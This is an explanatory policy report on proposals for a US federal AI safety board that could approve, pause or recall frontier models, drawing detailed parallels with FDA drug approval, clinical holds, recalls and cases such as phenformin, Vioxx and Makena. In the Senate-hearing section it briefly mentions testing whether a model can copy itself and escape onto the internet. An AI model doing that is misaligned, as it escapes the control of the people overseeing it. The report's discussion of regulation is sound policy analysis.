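# A Federal AI Safety Board with Power to Pause or Recall AI Systems: The Drug-Regulation and Financial-Stability Models

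## What a federal AI safety board would be, and what exists now

A federal AI safety board is a proposed US government body with the power to review the most capable artificial intelligence models before release, to halt a model's development or use, and to withdraw a model already on the market. No such board exists as of December 2026. Its supporters usually base the idea on one of two existing bodies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug and monitors the drug afterwards. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators that Congress set up after the 2008 crisis, looks for firms whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

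Versions of the proposal differ on who would run the board and how much of the testing it would do itself. In all of them, the board could order a company not to release a model, and the company would have to obey.

### Frontier models, training and release

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, so most AI would fall outside the board's authority. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a contract and plan an experiment, while a program for reading X-rays does only that. Because the highest available capability keeps rising, a statute needs a measurable threshold, and bills often base it on the amount of computing power used in training.

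A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer (the company that makes the model) uses software on specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights until the model predicts that data well. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months. Further training turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. The result is a large file that people outside the company may not know exists.

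Release is a separate decision, which can come much later or never. In the meantime, the developer tests the model and may have its own staff use it. A rule that applies only at release therefore does not cover training or internal use, so a regulator worried about accidents inside the company would need to act before release.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then block a customer, add a filter or switch the model off for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model, including by training away its safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026. A developer can easily comply with an order to withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. If people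 have already downloaded the weights, the developer can take down the official download page but cannot recall their copies.

### An adviser, an investigator and a testing centre

The United States has already had a federal AI safety board, but it had no power to pause or recall AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, under an executive order of President Biden. DHS's official notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), describes the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature". The Secretary of Homeland Security could appoint up to 35 members and dismiss them at will. They were to advise the Secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power, transport and finance, and had no role in deciding whether a developer should release a particular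 model. The members included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. It is reasonable for company heads to serve as advisers, but it would be awkward for them to sit on a board that rules on their own companies' products.

The board lasted less than a year. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished it and seven other groups, effective March 7, 2025. Because one Secretary had set it up by notice, a later one could close it the same way. A board created by statute would be harder to remove.

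The term "safety board" also suggests the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. After a plane crash, its staff examine the wreckage and records, determine the probable cause and recommend changes. The Transportation Department must answer a recommendation within 90 days but may refuse to carry it out. A different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, has the power to ground aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes and long before investigators had finished. The NTSB has already analysed crashes of self-driving cars, as Raji and colleagues noted in a paper on AI audits that the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, quotes in its study of the FDA model. An AI board modelled on the NTSB could find out why a model did harm, but it would have to ask another body to stop the model.

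The third body does test frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST (2025), it was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI in 2026, after President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

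According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's work includes making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards, and evaluating whether models pose cyber, biological or chemical dangers. It also assesses foreign systems, including GLM-5.2. Nothing on the list lets the centre order a developer to do anything, so a company can still release a model that gets a bad result. The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which would be an unusual task for a regulator.

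CAISSI is small, too. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also described the centre as reporting informally to the White House, which is now disputed. It said the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that seems too strong, since NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much a model adds to what its users can do. Members of Congress had complained more narrowly that reports on how safely particular systems performed had disappeared.

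As of June 2026, the centre also had no statute of its own. That month the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Where the idea came from

According to the AI Now Institute, people have been proposing an "FDA for AI" since 2017. An early version was Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms*. Tutt argued that complex drugs resemble algorithms whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect, and that the FDA had met steep resistance at every stage before it became an established part of American government. Opponents Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". AI Now saw the appeal of making companies vet their systems before releasing them to the public,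 but worried that approval could become box-ticking or fall under the industry's influence.

The idea reached a much larger audience on May 16, 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held a hearing on AI oversight. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English. Their answers are in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, a rush transcript with some garbled passages.

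Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, first asked for a safety review like the FDA's "prior to widespread deployment". If a company was going to introduce something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He then asked for a nimble agency to monitor products already in use, with "authority to call things back", and finally for money for safety research. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* also reports his proposals for the review and the call-back power.

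Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

So the popular memory of the hearing is right, though both men qualified their proposals. Marcus favoured the FDA model "at least as part of it" and said he was not an expert in designing agencies. He did insist on a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Qualified outside scientists would judge it, and the developer would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for future systems approaching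 human-level general intelligence, and that the models of 2023 did not need them.

Altman also said that basing the threshold for regulation on computing power would be easiest, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. Altman preferred a threshold based on capability, which is harder to define but, in Altman's view, more accurate. It could cover models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, for example, or models that can help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules or none.

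The two requests could lead to boards that act at different stages. Marcus's review comes just before wide release. Altman's licence for an "effort" could also cover training, and an agency able to revoke it could stop a training run. Neither man explicitly listed a power to pause, but Altman's wording could include one.

The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Montgomery said Congress should define the highest-risk uses and require impact assessments and disclosure. Hirono doubted that this would work, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and a regulator cannot tell in advance which it will do. Every proposal for a board with power over models relies on some version of this argument. Hirono also had trouble picturing a licensing scheme, and Kennedy was not sure about Marcus's review.

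### The position in December 2026

No federal statute requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. The FDA does approve medical devices that contain AI, but because of their medical purpose. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Federal testing is nominally voluntary under CAISSI's agreements and a June 2026 executive order, although that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In late September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary,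 and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) includes a description of it as "nonbinding". The companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies meet these commitments.

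Congress has moved from holding hearings to drafting bills, but it has not passed any. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, with Trump still opposed to regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill. A House bill would let DHS order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any of these bills that have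 not passed by January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Trump could still veto a bill passed by the new Congress.

### The four powers

In its fullest form, the proposal would give a board four powers. Prior approval would bar a developer from releasing a model until the board found that it met a standard. A pause order would temporarily stop a model's training, testing or use, or delay its release. A recall would take a released model out of use. The FDA has some version of each of these three powers for the products it oversees. The fourth, systemic-risk designation, comes from financial regulation and applies to companies rather than models. It is a formal finding that a firm's failure or conduct could damage a whole system, and it places the firm under stricter supervision. Congress could grant any one of the four powers without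 the others.

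## How the FDA approves, halts and recalls products

Under section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for that drug is in effect. The company therefore has to persuade the FDA to approve the drug, and the FDA can keep it off the market without proving that it is dangerous. The statute gives this authority to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who has delegated almost all of it to the FDA.

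### From the laboratory to human trials

A company with a promising compound first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. To test it on people, the company must ship an unapproved drug to doctors. The statute normally prohibits this but allows an exemption for drugs that qualified experts are investigating. The company claims the exemption by filing an investigational new drug application (IND), which describes the planned trial, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the results of earlier studies. It must then wait 30 days, after which the trial may begin without formal permission unless the FDA has objected. Investigators must tell the participants that the drug is experimental and, with narrow exceptions, get their consent.

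Human testing usually has three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to see how the body handles it and which doses are tolerable. In Phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients with the disease and look for early signs of benefit and common side effects. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, which provides most of the evidence for approval. Researchers thus expose more people to the drug only as they learn more about it. The testing takes years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market.

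The company and the FDA can agree in advance on what the main trials must show. If the company asks for a meeting about the design and size of those trials, the agency must hold one and put any agreement in the written record. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change the terms only with the company's consent or after the director of the reviewing division finds a new scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. Much of the negotiation concerns the end point, the outcome that the trial will measure. The AI Now Institute explains in its study of the FDA model that some trials use a surrogate end point, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a shrinking tumour can stand in for remission. Surrogates save time, but the measurement may improve without the patient getting better.

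### The application and the standard of proof

After the trials, the company applies for approval to sell the drug. The application contains full reports of the studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how and where the company will make it, and the proposed label. The FDA can also demand samples.

Congress set the standard for approving new drugs in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and in 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Under that law, an application took effect automatically if the government did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress amended the law to require companies to prove that a drug is effective as well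 as safe. Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug, so it could no longer go on sale by default because the agency was slow or understaffed.

A company must show that its drug works with "substantial evidence", which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label promises. A well-controlled study has a comparison group, so doctors' impressions and patients' testimonials do not count. The FDA traditionally expected at least two such trials, but the statute now lets it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. The company does not have to show that its drug is better than those already on sale, or that the effect is large.

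Safety has no such formula, but the company must run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and the FDA weighs the risks those tests reveal against the drug's benefits. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with side effects that would lead it to reject a headache pill.

The applicant bears the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, but also if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or if the agency has too little information to decide. After 1962 the burden fell on makers even for drugs already on sale. The FDA did not have to prove that products containing citrus bioflavonoid were ineffective before withdrawing their approvals. In a case about those products, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the FDA's Commissioner withdrew the approvals after the maker offered no well-controlled studies of effectiveness.

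The FDA approves a drug as safe and effective for the condition, dose and patients on its label. A company that wants to market the drug for another use needs new evidence and a further approval. Doctors may still prescribe it for other purposes, a practice called off-label use, and they often do. The FDA's approval therefore doesn't cover every way a drug is used after release, even if its composition never changes.

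### Deadlines, fees and outside advice

By law, the FDA has 180 days to approve a drug application or offer the company a hearing on whether it can be approved. In practice, the agency works to different targets, which it negotiates with the industry under the user-fee programme that Congress created in 1992. It aims to finish most standard reviews within ten months and most priority reviews, which are for drugs that could be a significant improvement, within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start 60 days after the company applies. If the FDA misses a target, the company still cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

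Companies pay for much of the FDA's review work in exchange for predictable reviews. The fee for a full application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and the company owes it whatever the FDA decides. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the President's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would give the FDA $7.2 billion, including $3.9 billion from user fees. The fees let the agency hire reviewers without waiting for Congress to provide the money, but the regulated industries then supply more than half of its budget and negotiate over its performance targets. The laws authorising the main medical fees expire on September 30, 2027, so Congress has to revisit the arrangement.

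The FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside specialists for difficult decisions. The committee hears from the company and agency staff, usually in public, and then votes. The agency is not bound by the result, though going against a lopsided vote is awkward.

If the reviewers are not satisfied, they normally send the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can address them and reapply. The company can instead have a hearing and, if the agency issues a final refusal, appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days. The court must accept the agency's factual findings if the evidence adequately supports them. The refusal stays in force during the case unless the court orders otherwise.

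### Why companies comply

A drug company spends years, and often hundreds of millions of dollars, before it can earn anything from a new product. If it withholds data or runs a poor trial, it mostly delays its own revenue. It could hardly sell a prescription drug secretly without approval, since it needs doctors, pharmacies and insurers to handle the product. The AI Now Institute attributes much of the FDA's power to this control over access to the market. Most drug makers will apply again, so the agency's ability to refuse future products also discourages them from misleading it about the current one.

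AI Now argues, from incentives rather than measurements, that this power drops considerably once a drug is on sale. The incentives do change. Before approval, every month of delay costs the company money, but afterwards the company earns money while the agency decides what to do. Patients and doctors who rely on the drug may also take the company's side. The FDA's powers to stop a drug also become harder to use after approval.

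### Halting a trial

The clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one in progress, is the easiest of these powers for the FDA to use. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* page, if a trial has not started, nobody may receive the drug. If it is under way, the company cannot recruit new participants, and existing participants are expected to stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can apply to all of a drug's trials or only some.

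The FDA can put a trial on hold if it endangers participants, if the investigators are not qualified, if the document that informs them about the drug is misleading, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. In Phases 2 and 3, it can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its stated objectives, since exposing patients to an experimental drug is hard to justify if nobody will learn anything from it.

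Before halting a drug trial with a clinical hold, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The director of the division reviewing the drug, a fairly senior scientific manager, usually issues the order and can do so by telephone. The FDA must then send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has answered each point, the agency has another 30 days to decide whether the answer is good enough. The trial cannot resume until the FDA notifies the company that it may. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the agency's comments on a trial plan are only advice unless it orders a hold.

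A middle-ranking official can use this strong power without a prior hearing. That is tolerable partly because few people depend on an experimental drug, but a hold can be a serious loss for patients with no other treatment.

### Withdrawing an approval

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA normally removes it by withdrawing its approval, but it must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The agency can withdraw approval if experience shows that the drug is unsafe for its approved use, or if new evidence means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. It can also do so if substantial evidence of effectiveness is now lacking or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. Other statutory grounds include repeated failure to keep records and uncorrected faults in manufacturing or labelling.

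Once a drug is on sale, the company formally still has to be able to show that it is safe and effective. But the FDA has to start any case for removing the drug and assemble new evidence, and the drug normally stays on sale until the case ends.

The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval without a hearing. Under *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, a regulation in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the agency can tell a company that a problem is serious enough to take the drug off the market and ask it to waive its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval without making a finding against the company and publishes a short summary of both sides' reasons. The public gets a faster result, and the company avoids an official finding that could matter in lawsuits by patients.

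Companies also stop selling drugs for commercial reasons, far more often than for medical ones. Kurt Karst, a food and drug lawyer, counted 215 FDA notices on why particular drugs had left the market, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. Only 11, about 5 percent, included a finding that safety or effectiveness was the reason. The count covers only drugs that had already left the market, so it cannot show how many unsafe or ineffective drugs were still being sold.

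### The emergency power and phenformin

A hearing can take many months, but the statute has an exception for urgent cases. If the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary may suspend an approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. Congress requires the Secretary to make this decision personally and not delegate it to the FDA. Such a suspension of a brand-name drug also suspends its generic versions, according to the eCFR.

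The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, as the post was then called, first used the power in 1977, against phenformin, a pill for adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. In some patients the drug caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug available, and Judge Corcoran recounted the events in *Memorandum and Order*.

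An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in October 1976 to take phenformin off the market. The manufacturers changed the label in January 1977. On April 22 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary to use the emergency power. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on May 6, with hearings due to start in October, and held a public hearing on the petition on May 13. The Secretary suspended the approvals on July 25 and gave the companies 90 days, until October 23, to end general marketing. The order came nine months after the committee's vote, and general sales were due to stop a year after the vote.

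The FDA's Bureau of Drugs estimated that phenformin was killing between 4 and 60 patients a month by causing lactic acidosis. Ordinary proceedings could take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die. These ranges are wide, and the Secretary acknowledged conflicting testimony about how common the condition was, but even the low estimates implied avoidable deaths. Norway and Canada had already stopped selling the drug, and several diabetes clinics in major American hospitals had stopped using it.

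To decide whether the hazard was imminent, the Secretary considered how severe and how likely the harm would be while ordinary proceedings ran their course. He also considered the risk to current patients of losing the drug, the chance that the proceedings would end in withdrawal, and whether a milder measure would protect the public. Corcoran rejected the doctors' and patients' argument that an imminent hazard had to be a sudden crisis, which data that had been around for some time could not reveal. He held that serious harm only had to be substantially likely within the time the normal process would realistically take. He also held that disagreement among respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary, and that the statute clearly allowed suspension before a hearing.

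The plaintiffs also objected that an emergency order with a 90-day delay was a contradiction. The Secretary wanted time to move patients onto other treatments, and planned to keep a limited supply for the few people for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Corcoran found this reasonable. But at the bureau's own death rate for the drug, between 12 and 180 people would have died from it during those 90 days if its use had not fallen.

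The FDA removed phenformin in November 1978, about eighteen months after it began ordinary proceedings and well beyond the bureau's estimate, so the suspension probably prevented many deaths. Phenformin remains the only well-known use of the suspension power on a human drug. When the Health Research Group later made a similar request about two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, Secretary Margaret Heckler refused and chose stronger labels, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. A power that only a cabinet member can use is hard to abuse, but that person must also attend to everything else in a very large department.

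### What a recall is

The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010) defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the laws the agency enforces, and against which the agency would otherwise take legal action. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which can mean any removal of a product from the market. A correction can be as simple as a new label. Many drug recalls cover only certain batches, such as contaminated ones, and the company keeps selling the rest.

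A recall retrieves or repairs units that a company has already shipped, while a withdrawal of approval ends the company's permission to sell more. A regulator may need both to remove a dangerous drug from the market completely.

The company carries out the recall. The FDA's *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) describes the information the company should provide, including batch numbers, the quantity distributed and a list of direct customers. The company decides how far down the supply chain the recall should go, whether to wholesalers, pharmacies or patients, and should have a plan for finding customers who do not respond. Most of this would be impossible without the distribution records that other rules require companies to keep. The FDA checks whether the company has notified its customers properly and removed the product, and can take further action if the recall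 is not working.

The agency sorts recalls into three classes by degree of danger. Redica's *Drug Recall*, an industry glossary, defines the two more serious classes, and the FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022) defines the mildest.

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
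- **Class III:** the product is not likely to harm anyone's health, although it still breaks the rules.

A recall's class describes the hazard, regardless of whether the recall is compulsory. A company can start a Class I recall on its own initiative.

### When the FDA can order a recall

Most drug recalls are formally voluntary. In answers from 2010, the FDA states that it "does not have authority to mandate a recall of a human drug". If a company refuses a recall request, the agency has to ask a court to seize the product or issue an injunction against selling it. Companies know this and usually act first, so the term "voluntary" understates the pressure they are under.

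The FDA can issue the order itself for many other products. Its 2020 guide lists infant formula, medical devices, food, tobacco, electronic products that emit radiation, human tissue, and biological products such as vaccines and blood products. It also lists controlled substances, drugs such as opioids that the government restricts because people may abuse them.

That last power dates from 2018 and is the main exception to the rule about drugs. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must find a reasonable probability that the substance would cause serious harm or death, which is essentially the test for a Class I recall. After giving the company a chance to consult, it can order everyone in the supply chain to stop distribution immediately. It must offer an informal hearing within ten days, and can then cancel the order, continue it or turn it into a recall. The agency may not order a recall if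 removing the drug would endanger health more than leaving it in use. Only the Secretary, the director of the FDA's drug centre or someone senior to that director can make the decision after the hearing, so a cabinet member does not have to sign it.

The procedures for food and cosmetics are similar, except that the FDA must first invite the company to recall the product voluntarily. For food, the hearing must be held within two days of the order. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal year 2024 records no use of the food power. Companies may be complying because the power exists, or the agency may be reluctant to use it.

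Congress has extended the FDA's power to order recalls one type of product at a time. In 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products*, the FDA could only ask companies to recall food, drugs and cosmetics. A law signed in January 2011 let it order food recalls. A 2022 law did the same for cosmetics, as the law firm Wiley describes in *FDA Explains Its Mandatory Cosmetics Recall Authority* (2026). The FDA still cannot order recalls of most prescription drugs.

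Some members of Congress have tried to change this. Brennan (2017), in *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal*, reported on a bill by Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut to let the FDA order drug recalls, a power that Brennan noted many people assume it already has. In March 2026 Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced another bill, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, which would mostly replace "controlled substance" with "drug" in the 2018 law. The House sent it to committee, and Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026) does not include it among the FDA bills that had advanced by early August. The U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*, in a version that includes laws passed in 2026, still has the old wording. Next year's renewal of the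 user-fee laws would be a natural opportunity to try again.

### Vioxx: the company acted first

Vioxx was a popular arthritis pill made by Merck. The FDA approved it in 1999 as a stronger and safer alternative to painkillers that upset the stomach, according to Drug Discovery and Development, a trade magazine. The following year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller, but that more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right.

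The FDA could not simply order a new warning, and a revised label did not appear until April 2002. Meanwhile, Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. This trial did have a placebo group, and people taking Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking the placebo. The difference emerged after 18 months of use. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. Patients who needed a similar painkiller could still take Pfizer's Celebrex, which made the loss of Vioxx easier to accept.

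The FDA never used its power to withdraw or suspend the drug's approval. A formal recall power would probably have made little difference, because for most of the drug's five years on sale the agency lacked evidence strong enough to justify an order. A large placebo-controlled study begun earlier might have provided that evidence, but the FDA had only limited authority to require one after approval. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale and to order label changes.

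### Makena: the company refused

The FDA took years to act on Makena even though it had the evidence. Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. In 2011 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, a faster route for serious conditions that can rely on a surrogate measure or an early clinical result. In return, the company must run a further trial to confirm the benefit. In the original study, about 37 percent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy, compared with 55 percent on placebo.

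Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019. Roughly 11 percent of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies in the treated group were no healthier. That October, an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawing the approval. The FDA's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company requested the hearing it was entitled to. The company argued that the new trial, conducted mostly outside the United States, had enrolled women at lower risk, and that the drug might still help high-risk Americans like those in the original study. The FDA's staff replied that they could find no group of women in whom the drug reliably worked.

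The hearing took place in October 2022, and this time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market. The FDA withdrew the approval on April 6, 2023, four years after the trial failed and two and a half years after the formal proposal. WFDD's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth* noted that Makena had been available for more than a decade although its maker had never proved that it worked.

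The company caused only part of the delay. The drug centre spent a year and a half deciding what to propose, and the agency took nearly as long again to get from granting a hearing to a final decision. The case was also harder than it looks from the trial results, because no other approved drug existed and some doctors worried about leaving patients with nothing. The emergency power was of little use, because a drug that does not work exposes people to side effects and false hope but is hard to call an imminent hazard.

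Oral phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold remedies, shows how long the FDA can take to act when a product seems harmless. According to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, an expert panel accepted it as effective based on fourteen studies, though only a few had found any benefit and the manufacturer had paid for most of the fourteen. The FDA did not announce plans to remove it from the list of accepted decongestants until November 2024, about 50 years later.

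Congress responded to cases like Makena in December 2022, while the FDA was still deciding what to do about that drug. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. If the trial fails, the company gets notice, a meeting with the Commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal, instead of the full hearing that kept Makena on sale.

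## Prior approval applied to AI models

Drug approval combines compulsory testing with a veto based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and argue that the two parts strengthen each other, because companies test thoroughly to get the agency's consent and the agency can use the results to make an informed decision. Many rules include only one of these parts. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report certain test results but did not let the government stop a release because of them.

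Some proposals that sound like an FDA for AI would require testing without giving anyone the power to reject a model. To create an approval system, Congress would have to decide what the board approves, when a developer must apply, and what the developer must show.

### Models, versions, uses and developers

Most proposals apply to models and use computing power to decide which ones to cover. The usual threshold, borrowed from Biden's order, is 10^26 arithmetic operations over the whole of training. Developers can calculate this total before they start, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. In *Certified Safe*, a detailed design for an AI approval process, Salvador (2024) points out that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters and was outperformed two years later by a model with 7 billion. A fixed threshold would therefore go out of date, as Altman warned in 2023.

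The AI Now Institute raises a different objection, that a system's danger depends closely on where people use it. It also asks who would count as an AI company. A definition that covers companies building systems for internal use would include Walmart, but one that leaves them out could miss a company that buys a model, retrains it and uses it.

A model also changes after its first release. Developers fine-tune it, training it further to change its behaviour or add skills. They and their customers also build scaffolding, software that gives the model tools or lets it make repeated attempts at a task. Scaffolding can make a model much more capable without changing its weights. If a board had to approve each version separately, it would face a constant stream of small changes, including urgent safety fixes, but if it approved the model only once, the system in use a year later could be quite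 different from the one it reviewed.

The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell note that an AI regulator would first have to judge whether a finding about one version of a model applied to the next.

Approving uses would be closer to what the FDA does, since the FDA approves a drug for the condition on the label. It would also suit AI Now's point about context. However, someone can steal a model before it has any approved use, and the developer's own staff can use it without selling anything. Salvador adds that the agencies responsible for particular uses would lack the access to the underlying model needed to judge it.

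In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. They were writing about regulation in general, but a board could apply the idea to licences. It would examine a company's security, testing and management, and the licence would remain valid when the company updated a model. A well-run company can still release a dangerous model, so the board would also need some power over individual releases.

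### Before training, before internal use or before release

Release is the easiest point to regulate because outsiders can see it. Two Senate bills, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Their deployment rules would therefore not cover internal use.

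Salvador wants the approval process to start before training, mainly because of theft. Anyone who steals the weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, whereas an unreleased model is still worth stealing. But before training there is no model to test. A board could check the company's plans, predictions and security, much as the FDA reviews a proposed trial, but it would have to judge the model itself later.

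Internal use is the hardest stage to police. It involves no customers or announcement, so the board would depend on inspections, whistleblowers and the company's own records. Yet this is also when a developer knows least about its new model, and when its staff may give the model access to valuable code and computers.

### Proof of safety, or benefits that outweigh the risks

Under the stricter standard, a developer would have to prove that its model was safe. The board would list unacceptable results, such as giving a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen, and the developer would have to show with high confidence that the model would not produce them. Aviation works roughly like this, since regulators do not certify an aircraft that fails a fire-safety requirement, even if it is fast. The board would not need to estimate a model's economic value, but it would have to decide how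 much confidence is enough, since no test can rule out all risk.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and in 2023 Gary Marcus asked for the same approach to AI. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, also has a benefit-risk standard. Such a standard lets a regulator accept some danger in return for the benefits. But a patient who takes a risky cancer drug consents to the risk and also gets the benefit. With a frontier model, the users and the developer get most of the immediate benefit, while an epidemic engineered with the model's help could kill people who had never used it.

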